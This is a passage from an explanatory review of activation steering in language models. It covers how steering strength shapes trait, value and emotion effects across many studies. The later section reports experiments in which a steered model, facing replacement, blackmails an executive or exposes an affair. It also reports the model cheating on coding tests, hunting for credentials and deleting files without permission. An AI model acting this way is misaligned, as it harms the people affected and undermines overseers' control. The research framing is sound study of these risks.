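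The results for general performance were the clearest. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy formed a U shape around zero steering strength in all the models and leveled off at large values. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell as the experimenters steered the models toward evil.

### Which assumptions fail in real models

The least realistic assumption is that a concept is a set of words. Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of tokens and that real contexts mix several concepts. This matters especially for values, because an honest answer and a dishonest one can use nearly the same vocabulary. Adding up the probabilities of honest words would miss the difference.

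The simplified model also changes a token's score by the same amount in every context. A vector for ruthlessness should make the model answer "yes" when asked if it would lie to get ahead, and "no" when asked if it would admit a costly mistake. A fixed shift toward "yes" cannot produce both answers. On a balanced questionnaire like the one Bigelow and colleagues used, it could never raise average agreement with a persona above 50 percent if the model started out disagreeing with that persona. A vector added at a middle layer can produce both answers because later layers combine it with the content of the question.

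Those later layers also make the effect of the push nonlinear. *RealControlBench* (2026) gives a more general mathematical account, in which the effect of steering is approximately linear only near the starting point. It also gives an explicit bound on how the approximation worsens as the strength rises. The paper does not claim that every behavior has its own direction in activation space, or that steering is always better than prompting.

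The theory also makes the idealized assumption that the model is perfectly trained, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend on the grounds that language models memorize much of their training data. But chatbots are trained further after they learn to predict web text, so they may not minimize cross-entropy on that text, and a small amount of steering in the right direction could lower it. The U-shaped curves suggest that this effect was negligible for the vectors tested.

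### What happens to the other concepts

In the nine-letter alphabet, steering can change the probability of a concept it doesn't target. Suppose that after a context of capital letters, the next letter is a capital 90 percent of the time, lowercase 5 percent and Greek 5 percent, with the same pattern for the other two concepts. A vector made from lowercase contexts minus uppercase ones gives M = 2.89 for lowercase letters, −2.89 for capitals and 0 for Greek letters. Steering the model with this vector after a context of capitals gives these percentages.

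| Strength | Uppercase | Lowercase (target) | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 90.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 99.7 | 0.3 |

The probability of the Greek letters doubles, returns to its starting value and then falls almost to zero. This agrees with the second theorem, which also covers concepts other than the target. If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability goes to zero at extreme strengths in either direction. The formula and its proof both give zero, and the slides for a February 2026 talk by Damien Garreau, one of the paper's three authors, describe the curve as a bump. However, one sentence in the paper states that the probability returns to its original value.

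This outcome depends on the comparison texts. If half of the comparison contexts were Greek and half uppercase, M would be −1.45 for both groups, and the Greek letters would become less likely from the start. Two developers who build vectors for the same target from different comparison texts could therefore get opposite side effects at low strengths.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that a suitable vector raises the probability of its target concept without changing the probabilities of other concepts, provided that the concepts can vary independently, as gender and capitalization can. Taimeskhanov and colleagues say their own result "slightly disagrees" with this, and attribute the difference to the models' assumptions and to how each paper defines a concept's probability.

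Under the 2023 theorem, a conditional probability within a pair of words stays constant, such as the chance of "King" given that the next word is either "king" or "King". Suppose the probabilities after "Long live the" are 40 percent for "king", 10 for "King", 4 for "queen", 1 for "Queen" and 45 for "revolution". A vector for femaleness multiplies the probabilities of "queen" and "Queen" by 7.4, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 100 percent. "King" still makes up one-fifth of the combined probability of "king" and "King", as the theorem requires. But "revolution" falls from 45 to 34 percent, and the total for capitalized words rises from 11 to 13 percent.

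Both results can therefore be true of the same model. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the concepts divide up the whole vocabulary, so the other concepts cannot all stay constant while the target rises.

Park and colleagues also use a different kind of vector. They define it as a direction that leaves independent concepts unchanged, and estimate it from the model's word representations. A difference of means may change those concepts too. Park and colleagues tested their vectors on Llama 2 7B at strengths from 0 to 0.4. Steering from male to female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change the odds of "King" over "king".

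Three years later, the same three researchers and a colleague adopted a stricter standard in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). They point out that "logit differences are not probabilities". The gap between two tokens' scores can stay constant while both tokens lose probability to others. They steered the final layer of Gemma 3 4B to turn plain verbs into third-person forms, such as "maintain" into "maintains". Partway through the change, simply adding the vector moved a significant share of probability to the unrelated word "to".

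The reweighting formula explains this kind of leak. Adding a vector just before the softmax always multiplies each probability by an exponential factor, even without the simplified model's assumptions. If an unrelated word's factor lies between those of the old and new verb forms, the word can gain probability at first and lose it later, as "happy" did in the joy example. The leak was smaller when nearly all the probability started on words with a counterpart, such as "maintain" and "maintains", and the vector moved probability only between counterparts. A difference-of-means vector often met this condition, although the ranking of the other words could still change.

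It may also be impossible for every concept to have an independent direction. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. At most two directions in that space can be at right angles to each other, so a push along one must affect at least one of the others. Real models have thousands of dimensions but may represent far more concepts than that.

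*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that as the strength rose from 15 to 45 in Llama 3.2 3B, ordinary steering increased the target values and the unintended changes in other values roughly in proportion. This doesn't contradict the limit of zero for side effects, which applies only at extreme strengths and to concepts with separate vocabularies. Related values share words, so steering toward one can raise another over the whole range of strengths a developer would use. A corrected version of the method still raised the target values while keeping the unintended changes below 50 percent on the paper's measure.

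### Choosing a strength in two steps

To narrow the search for a good strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the model still works properly, before its probability collapses onto a few tokens or its output stops depending on the prompt. They then suggest searching below that point for the strength that expresses the concept most, within a fixed limit on the loss of quality.

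In the joy example, a developer might allow cross-entropy to rise by at most 0.25. Strength 1 raises it by 0.21 and produces a joyful word 49 percent of the time. Strength 2 produces a joyful word 83 percent of the time but raises cross-entropy by 1.03, so the developer would choose a strength slightly above 1.

The procedure still requires measurements at many strengths, and the paper does not compare it with a simple search. Flaws in the developer's measures also affect which strength it selects. If the judge accepts any joyful word, for example, the second step would favor the highest strength within the quality limit, even if a lower one gave better answers. Because each token's peak depends on the context, a strength chosen on one set of prompts may be too high for others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave for future work a rule that adapts the strength to each prompt.

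## Trait vectors swept from weak to strong, and steering to a set target

To find a steering vector's response curve, experimenters run a sweep, in which they keep the vector fixed, raise the steering strength in steps, and score the model's answers at each step. Two sweeps of personality traits and similar behaviors, on closely related models, gave different results. As the strength increased, the trait rose and then faded in one sweep but kept rising throughout the other.

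### A peak in one sweep, a steady rise in the other

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits such as extraversion, misaligned behavior such as deception, types of people such as pirates and vegans, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits such as writing in capitals. For each behavior, they ran 20 questions under five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, then built a difference-of-means vector from the activations. They added the vector at layer 15, with strengths from 1 to 20.

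GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 on the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score rose at small steering strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large strengths. A minority of behaviors, mostly formatting habits, scored higher under stronger steering. Most of the others trended downward overall, which suggests that their scores peaked early in the range.

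Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, found no such peak in Llama 3 8B. They trained a classifier to distinguish activations for high-trait text from those for low-trait text, and used its weights as the vector. The steered model then wrote a short sentence about itself in response to each statement in a Big Five questionnaire, and GPT-4 scored how strongly the sentence agreed with the statement. The score rose monotonically from negative to positive strengths for all three traits in the sweep. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B also gave monotone curves.

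| | Sweep with a peak | Sweep with a steady rise |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors | 50, in five groups | 3 Big Five traits |
| Data for each vector | 200 examples | About 10,000 text samples |
| Strengths | 1 to 20 | Negative to positive, within a limit on perplexity |
| Answers | Free answers to questions | One sentence of under 15 words per statement |
| Score | 0 to 100 | 1 to 5 |

The strengths are not comparable, because Hoppe and colleagues scaled every vector to a length of 1. The limit in the table, which matters more, excludes every setting at which perplexity rose by more than 50 percent over the unsteered model. Perplexity, *e* raised to the cross-entropy, measures how badly a model predicts text.

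### What the perplexity limit removes

In the sweep by Bas and Novak, the trait faded at strengths where coherence was also collapsing. A perplexity limit tends to remove those strengths. In the invented joy example from the theory of scaling, the probability of "happy" peaks at strength 1.39, but perplexity has already risen 50 percent (0.41 in cross-entropy) at a strength of about 1.34. An experimenter who counted only "happy" and dropped every setting above that limit would miss the decline and report that the dial is monotone.

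But the three personality traits were still rising when the text approached the limit, since the filtered curves would have shown any earlier peak. A reversal beyond the limit would stay hidden, so a vector could behave this way and still produce an inverted U over a wider range.

The useful settings are also close to the limit. When Hoppe and colleagues steered three traits at once, they raised extraversion from 3.50 to 4.20 and neuroticism from 2.88 to 4.1, and lowered agreeableness from 4.00 to 2.62. Perplexity rose 46 percent, from 9.95 to 14.54. They had trained the vectors in sequence, adjusting each for the effects of the ones before it. With vectors trained separately, perplexity reached 27.16 and extraversion only 3.62.

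Their method for building a finished slider also cuts off the lower end. The lowest setting is the weakest strength with a statistically significant effect, and the highest is the strength that maximizes the trait while staying within the quality limits. This is sensible design, but a slider built this way can't show a threshold at the bottom or a reversal at the top, so a smooth slider is weak evidence that the vector's effect is smooth across all strengths.

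Other differences between the sweeps may matter too. Bas and Novak found that their vegan vector peaked at lower strengths when they built it from fewer examples, so the much larger training sets of Hoppe and colleagues may have moved the peak to a higher strength. Short answers also leave less room for the text to become incoherent. When given a questionnaire statement about having few artistic interests, the steered model replied that it was "a total diva". This barely addresses the statement, and Hoppe and colleagues had no separate rating for relevance.

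The choice of traits is a less convincing explanation. In Bas and Novak's sweep, personality traits peaked lower and faded earlier than types of people did. That is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison in the same paper, where steered personality traits scored 90.8 on average and types of people only 67.1.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) helps settle the matter because its sweep had no such filter. It steered models while they summarized texts and scored the summaries with existing classifiers and word-based measures. The averages below are for news articles and the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters. Positive strengths on the third dial steer toward simpler language.

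| Attribute | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Focus on a topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Sentiment rises at every step, but the last increase is more than twice as large as any other. Toxicity has a threshold. Reading difficulty falls as intended until the last step, where it rises. This rise may be noise, because the spread between summaries doubled at that setting.

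Braun and colleagues tested steering strengths from −5 to 5 on Llama 3 8B. Sentiment kept rising with strength. Topical focus rose up to a strength of 2 but fell at 5, where the text had degraded. Toxicity changed only from 2 upward, probably because safety training suppresses it. Across the models, text quality dropped substantially beyond 2 in either direction. Without those settings, topical focus would have looked monotone, toxicity would have seemed almost unresponsive to steering, and sentiment would have shown the same pattern.

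So the exclusion rule could explain most of the conflict over whether a reversal exists. We can't tell exactly how much, because Hoppe and colleagues plot only the settings that passed, and Bas and Novak measured coherence instead of perplexity.

The sentiment curve also shows that scores can rise steadily even as the text becomes unusable. At high steering strengths, the summaries turned into repeated words associated with the steering direction, which a word-based sentiment tool can still score highly.

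Adding a prompt moved the thresholds. Llama 3B became much more toxic at moderate steering strengths only when the prompt also asked for toxicity. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 alone. This fits Bigelow and colleagues' theory that the effects of prompting and steering add in log-odds.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

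Each point on these curves is an average over many prompts, so a curve can rise even if some prompts' scores do not. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's master's thesis, measures how many do not. Llama 2 7B Chat answered two-choice questions from 36 datasets, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For 500 questions per dataset, Braun measured how steering at strength 1 changed the log-odds of the answer that fits the target behavior.

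Steering raised the average but moved about a third of the questions the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. Even in the six datasets where steering worked best, it was between 9.5 and 22.5 percent, depending on how Braun built the vectors. In the six worst, it was around half.

An average can hide questions that move the wrong way. If 67 of 100 questions gain 3 points of log-odds and the other 33 lose 1.5, the mean is still a gain of about 1.5. But some of these wrong moves don't matter to a user, and counting them gives a fall from 99 to 98 percent in the probability of the intended answer the same weight as a fall from 60 to 40 percent.

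Better training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven kinds, including some with explicit instructions and worked examples, and none was clearly best. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions. If they point in many directions, their average does not represent any one of them well.

Braun also found that vectors were more reliable when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the separation of the two groups and the success of steering, but they measured separation by the size of the difference, while Braun divided the distance by the scatter within each group. The two results are compatible because groups can be far apart on average and still overlap if each is widely scattered.

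Averaging across prompts can hide thresholds as well as reversals. Suppose a behavior switches from off to on at a strength of 0.1 for one prompt, 0.2 for the next, and so on up to 1.0 for the tenth. The average would rise in ten equal steps, even though the change on each prompt is abrupt. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives a reason to expect some variation in thresholds between prompts, because the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the context.

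In Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, vectors built from examples of a writing preference can lose some of their effect when the models write summaries and emails. Each trait also becomes much weaker as more vectors are added, and the best balance between coherence and trait expression has to be found again for each combination.

### Setting the destination instead of the push

One reply to these problems is that steering shouldn't use a fixed push, because it moves every token's activation by the same amount, even when the activation already shows the trait. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, propose two methods that set the push separately for each token.

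Let v̂ be a steering direction of length 1, and let ρ = h · v̂ be the position of an activation h along it. Examples with the trait have an average position of μ₊ and a standard deviation of σ₊, and examples without it have an average of μ₋. A classifier sets the boundary m between them. The three methods are then:

- Fixed coefficient: h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)v̂ for every token.
- Target projection: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where the target is s = μ₊ + ασ₊.
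- Mirror projection: h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m.

The last two don't change a token that is already at or above the boundary. Suppose μ₋ = 2, μ₊ = 8, σ₊ = 1 and m = 5, and the dial α is 1.

| Starting position | Fixed coefficient | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The fixed push moves the last token to 12, far beyond the typical position of 8, although that token needed no correction. Target projection moves the first two tokens to the same position. It also moves a token at 4.9 to 9 but leaves a token at 5.1 where it is. Mirror projection avoids this jump because it moves the token at 4.9 only to 5.1.

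Herbster and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. Some system prompts told the model to hide a mistake it had made, and others made it dismissive toward upset users. The researchers then steered the model back toward honesty or compassion. Honesty is a value in the strict sense, so this experiment is closer to a value dial than most trait sweeps are.

On Llama, all three methods worked about equally well at their best settings, with honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of 71 to 78. They differed more in their side effects. The fixed push lowered scores on three tests of general ability even at its best setting, and small changes in the strength or layer made its results much worse. Mirror projection preserved ability best, and target projection did nearly as well except when it steered Llama toward honesty. In that case, ordinary exam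 questions produced activations near or below the honesty boundary, so the method also steered text unrelated to lying.

The effects carried over to new situations. On MASK, a benchmark in which instructions push models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6 percent to 81.2 percent with target projection and 75.5 percent with mirror projection. In a game where two impostors deceive their crewmates, steering the impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 percent to 95 percent with target projection and 80 percent with mirror projection.

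These are large changes in behavior, but they are differences between steering and no steering, so they do not show what half the correction would do. Herbster and colleagues also chose each setting to maximize the trait while keeping at least 90 percent of normal coherence, a filter much like the one in the personality sweep.

### Separating angle from length

An activation has a direction and a length, and adding a steering vector changes both. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separate the two effects in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They take an activation x of length r and a concept direction s of length 1. The concept score c is the cosine of the angle between x and s, so it is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when x points exactly along s. The unit vector v is the direction of what remains of x after removing the part along s.

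A target concept score γ replaces the steering strength as the dial. The six methods compared differ in whether they preserve the activation's length and whether they bring every token to the same target score.

| Method | New activation | Keeps length? | Same target for every token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed push | x + αs | no | no |
| Rescaled push | r(x + αs)/‖x + αs‖ | yes | no |
| Matched push | x + αs, with α chosen to reach γ | no | yes |
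| Rotation to a target | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | yes | yes |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | x turned toward s by Δθ | yes | no |
| Rotation with scaling | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) v) | only if β = 1 | yes |

Suppose two activations are at right angles to the concept, one of length 5 and the other of length 20. A fixed push of 5 gives the shorter one a concept score of 0.71 and the longer one only 0.24, so the same dial setting has very different effects on different tokens. Each equal increase in the push also turns an activation less than the one before. For the shorter activation, pushes of 5, 10 and 15 give scores of 0.71, 0.89 and 0.95, so the geometry alone produces saturation.

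Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether models represent concepts in the direction or the length of their activations. They trained simple classifiers on activations from seven models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, using datasets for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction did almost as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

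An activation's length still affected fluency. Rotation to a target and the matched push leave an activation pointing in exactly the same direction, but at high targets rotation often raised perplexity much more and did more damage to general knowledge. With a target of 0.7, making the rotated activations 20 percent longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores for the target behavior changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The best length may be greater, because 20 percent was the largest increase tested.

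Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that a strong rotation leaves less room for other information. By the formula, if an activation starts at a right angle to the concept, rotating it to 0.7 shrinks the rest of the activation to 71 percent of its former size. The matched push leaves the rest unchanged and makes the activation 40 percent longer.

This explanation is incomplete. Each layer normalizes its input, so the next layer receives the same input from both methods. The difference must come from what the later layers add, which has a smaller relative effect when the activation is longer. Rescaling an ordinary fixed push also made little difference, so keeping the length constant is not always harmful.

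### Causal-Steer and the straight line

A fixed push can still appear to have a proportionate effect. *Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026), an ICLR paper, reports a "strong, approximately linear relationship" between steering strength and two aspects of an answer's style, its formality and the difficulty of its ideas.

Their main innovation is a way of making the vector that keeps out differences in topic. They train one small add-on that makes the model write formally and another that makes it write informally. They then run the same text through the model with and without an add-on and record how the activations change. Because the text is identical, the change comes from the add-on.

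They reverse the sign of the informal changes so that all the changes point toward formality, and keep only the eight main directions in which the changes vary. They then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the changes. Outliers affect this point less than they affect an average. Finally, they scale the resulting vector to length 1, multiply it by α, and add it to several layers.

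GPT-4.1 scored Qwen2.5 7B's answers to 100 questions from 1 to 10. Steering moved the average difficulty score from 2.77 at the simple end to 8.42 at the complex end, and the average formality score from 2.22 to 8.61. These ranges are wide, but the evidence that scores rise linearly with steering strength consists of plots, and the main text gives no measure of fit. For formality, GPT-4.1 was also told to give "standard model output" a 5. This keeps the middle of the curve near the middle of the scale, which makes a curve with ends near 2 and 9 look straighter. A straight line averaged over 100 questions could also hide sharp changes in individual answers.

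Most of the range can be achieved without the new method. A difference of means gave difficulty scores of 2.85 at the simple setting and 8.00 at the complex one when it used activations averaged over the whole answer, but 4.18 and 5.37 when it used only the last token. When Wang and colleagues removed the averaging over tokens from their own method, the complex setting scored slightly lower than the simple one (4.26 versus 4.73).

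The dial also had side effects. The judge rated Qwen's complex answers 8.59 for scientific accuracy and its simple ones 6.85. The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B, where complex answers scored 7.44 and simple ones 4.06. Relevance and fluency stayed high over a wide range of strengths but fell at the extremes. When the experimenters used both vectors together, turning up either difficulty or formality tended to raise the other. Chang and colleagues found the same link when they asked models to make texts harder to read.

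Human readers preferred Causal-Steer's answers to those of two other methods in 65 percent of comparisons for complex answers and 59 percent for simple ones. They judged only the two ends of the dial, not the steps between.

### Do even targets give even behavior?

Unlike a fixed push, a target seems to give each dial setting the same meaning for every token. Aparin and Gaintseva used targets of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which are evenly spaced as cosines but are 11.7, 12.5 and 14.4 degrees apart as angles. For an activation that starts at a right angle to the trait vector, reaching these targets takes pushes of 10, 31, 58 and 98 percent of the activation's length. No one has shown which of these scales, if any, corresponds to equal steps in what readers notice.

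The rest of the model then bends the curve further. Even a response with equal steps in log-odds has unequal steps in probability.

Side effects do not rise evenly, since the largest increases in perplexity came at high targets. Aparin and Gaintseva compare methods at matching targets, but they do not claim that equal changes in the target produce equal changes in behavior. The experiments by Herbster and colleagues don't settle the question either, because their main results use one chosen setting per method.

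Evenly spaced internal targets therefore remove one source of unevenness, the different starting points of different tokens, but they don't guarantee evenly spaced behavior. A developer who needs equal steps still has to measure the behavior and space the settings to match. In the news summaries, for example, sentiment rose from 0.20 at strength 1 to 0.79 at strength 2, so a developer who wanted 0.50 could try 1.5 first. This works for an average that rises steadily, but it doesn't correct the individual prompts that move the wrong way.

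## Emotion vectors in a blackmail test

Most sweeps of steering vectors measure what a model writes. An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 also measured what a model did. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tested how some of them changed the model's preferences and how often it resorted to blackmail. Emotions are not values in the strict sense, but whether a model blackmails someone reveals a good deal about its values.

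### A vector for each emotion

Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters who feel the emotion named by a given word, such as "happy", "calm" or "desperate". It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion word, about 205,000 in total. The researchers recorded the model's activations on each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. The "desperate" vector is therefore the difference between the model's average activations on desperate stories and on emotional stories in general, rather than on neutral text.

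Some of the remaining differences had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce them, the researchers found the main directions that together account for half of the variance in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, and removed them from every vector.

Steering strength is the length of the added emotion vector divided by the average length of the model's activations at the same layer. If that average is 100, strengths of 0.05 and 0.5 add vectors of length 5 and 50. Two emotions steered at the same strength therefore get vectors of the same length.

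### Preferences at a single strength

In the preference experiment, Sonnet 4.5 chose between every pair of 64 activities, presented in both orders, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

They also measured how active each emotion vector was while the model read about each activity. The correlation with the activity's Elo score was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". To test whether the vectors could cause preferences, they steered the model at strength 0.5 while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that was evenly matched with another would then win 77 percent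 of their contests after "blissful" steering and 15 percent after "hostile" steering.

Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the earlier correlation (r = 0.85). Sofroniew and colleagues call the effect proportional, but each vector contributes only one point, measured at strength 0.5, so the proportionality is across vectors, not along one dial. The correlation would be the same if "blissful" had reached its 212 points at strength 0.1 and stayed there, or had peaked at 400 points and fallen back to 212. The result can help a developer choose a vector, but not decide how strongly to apply it.

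In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) varied the strength of a single vector that runs from unpleasant to pleasant states. Each of seven open-weight models wrote six descriptions of each of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". In the cleanest version, the models wrote without steering. The researchers then ran the same text through each model again, so the visible text was identical at every strength. They steered the model only during the passages about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in.

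In OLMo-2-32B, the preference for the steered zone rose steadily from the most negative strength to the most positive. Five of the seven models showed a robust effect. In Gemma 3 27B, one of the exceptions, the effect shrank at the largest strengths. This is good evidence that an emotion dial can be monotone, but Berg and Kaiser measured the log-odds of the two zone names rather than how often a model picked each zone. They also capped each model's steering strength to keep its text coherent, which can hide a reversal at higher strengths.

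### Blackmail under "desperate" and "calm"

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a blackmail test in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers tested an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5; the released model rarely resorts to blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot resorted to blackmail 22 percent of the time across a set of similar scenarios.

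Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reports that the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72 percent and the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. *What Happens Inside Claude When It Decides to Blackmail Someone* (2026), an AI-generated podcast about the paper, also gives a figure for subtracting "calm" and lists the steering strength as 5 percent of the typical activation size. AI-generated podcasts are a weak source for numbers, though an attempt to replicate the test also used a strength of 0.05.

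| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" added | 0% |
| None | 22% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |

A push one-twentieth as long as a typical activation changed the blackmail rate by 50 percentage points, so the response is steep. Its shape is much less certain, because "desperate" has only two data points and a straight line fits any two points. For this reason, *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* argues that safety audits should report the shape of the response as well as its size at one strength.

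"Calm" has three data points, and the blackmail rate falls at each step, from 66 to 22 to 0 percent. The second drop is smaller in percentage points, but the rate could not have fallen any further. In log-odds, the first drop is 1.93, and a second drop of that size would leave a rate of about 4 percent. A modest number of runs could easily produce no cases at that rate, so the figures are compatible with equal steps in log-odds.

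A finer sweep by Jeong suggests a threshold instead. Jeong used a "calm" vector to steer GPT-2, a small model from 2019, away from aggressive text. A classifier's probability that the text was angry fell from 95 to 4 percent between strengths of 0.01 and 0.02. But GPT-2 always chose the most likely next token, so each strength produced only one text. The drop may reflect a switch from one text to another rather than how the average over many texts would change.

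How desperate a model sounds doesn't reliably show how far the dial has been turned. Anthropic also gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Subtracting "calm" led to more cheating and to outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning read as composed and methodical. A judge model rating the emotion in the text would have missed this change, which showed up in the amount of cheating.

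### When one harmful action replaces another

The "angry" vector increased blackmail at moderate strength, but the effect reversed at high strength. The model then exposed the affair to the entire company, which destroyed its leverage.

Blackmail is a narrow measure because it requires a threat to reveal something that is still secret. Some invented figures show how much this can matter.

| Outcome in 100 runs | No steering | Moderate anger | High anger |
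|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 20 | 45 | 15 |
| Affair exposed to the company | 0 | 5 | 60 |
| Neither | 80 | 50 | 25 |

As anger increases, blackmail becomes more common and then falls below its starting point. But the number of runs in which the model uses the affair against the executive rises from 20 to 50 to 75. A model can therefore take one specific action less often while the disposition behind it grows, and a developer who tracked only blackmail would conclude that high anger was safer than none.

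Besides increasing anger, strong steering can damage a model's ability to plan. This may partly explain why the model emailed everyone, which takes less planning than making a credible threat. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to measure the model's competence at each steering strength and count its other hostile actions.

A count of bad behavior can also fall because the model recognizes the behavior as unsafe. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests, Anthropic describes steering an early version with a feature for "unsafe and risky code". The test used a session in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it was not supposed to have. Turning the feature up reduced the searching, often because the model stopped, flagged the task as unsafe and refused. Turning it down also reduced the searching,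 because the model never considered it and pursued the task by ordinary means.

In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behavior, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused, well before its text became incoherent. Anthropic suggests that such a feature represents both the forbidden action and its bad connotations, and that weak steering mainly activates the action while strong steering activates the connotations. As with anger, the bad behavior rises and then falls as steering gets stronger, but here the model ends up refusing instead of causing a public scandal.

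Steering a model toward calm doesn't always make it safer. In the same system card, vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made it less likely. The positive emotions reduced how much the model deliberated before acting. There was a hint of this in the blackmail test too, where turning down the "nervous" vector increased blackmail. Whether steering an emotion makes a model safer therefore depends on whether the danger comes from panic or from too little deliberation.

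### Attempts to repeat the test on Gemma

*Gemotions*, an independent project, tried to replicate Anthropic's research using Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model. It used the same number of emotion words, with 1,000 stories for each, and ran the blackmail scenario 100 times per condition at strength 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
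| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |

The rates fall in the expected order, which *Gemotions* presents as evidence that the vectors influence behavior. But the steered rates differ from the unsteered one by only 3 to 5 points, and with 100 runs per condition, the margin of error on each difference is 9 or 10 points. Even the widest gap, between 82 and 91 percent, falls just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.06). If steering had no effect, the four rates would still fall in the expected order about one time in 12.

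Gemma's baseline rate of 86 percent left little room for a rise, as with some of the prompted values. This ceiling cannot explain why the "calm" vector had so little effect, because the rate could have fallen by 86 points but fell by only 4. It also does not fully explain the result for "desperate", because the change in log-odds that took Sonnet 4.5 from 22 to 72 percent would have taken Gemma from 86 to 98 percent.

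The project's published code suggests a simpler explanation. It adds the vector only when a layer processes more tokens at once than the prompt contains. By default, the software processes the whole prompt at once and then each new token by itself, so the vector would never be added. If the project used this default, all four conditions were the same unsteered experiment. The code also detects blackmail by counting phrases such as "affair", "expose" and "forward to", so it could classify an email exposing the affair to the whole company as blackmail and miss a reversal like the one for anger.

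Other replications have had more success reproducing the arrangement of emotion vectors than the effects of steering. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* that emotion vectors in two smaller open models were also arranged mainly from unpleasant to pleasant, but the study did not test steering. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* reproduced most of the findings it checked in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering worked in the wrong direction.

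*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small experiment on Gemma 3 12B, gives a fuller response curve for blackmail. It used one vector running from calm to desperate, built from 20 pairs of sentences, each pair describing the same situation with different emotions. The experimenter also checked whether the answers still made sense.

| Setting | Blackmail rate | Coherent answers |
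|---|---|---|
| −2 (calm) | 0% | 73% |
| −1 | 13% | 100% |
| 0 | 67% | 100% |
| +1 | 80% | 80% |
| +2 (desperate) | 0% | 7% |

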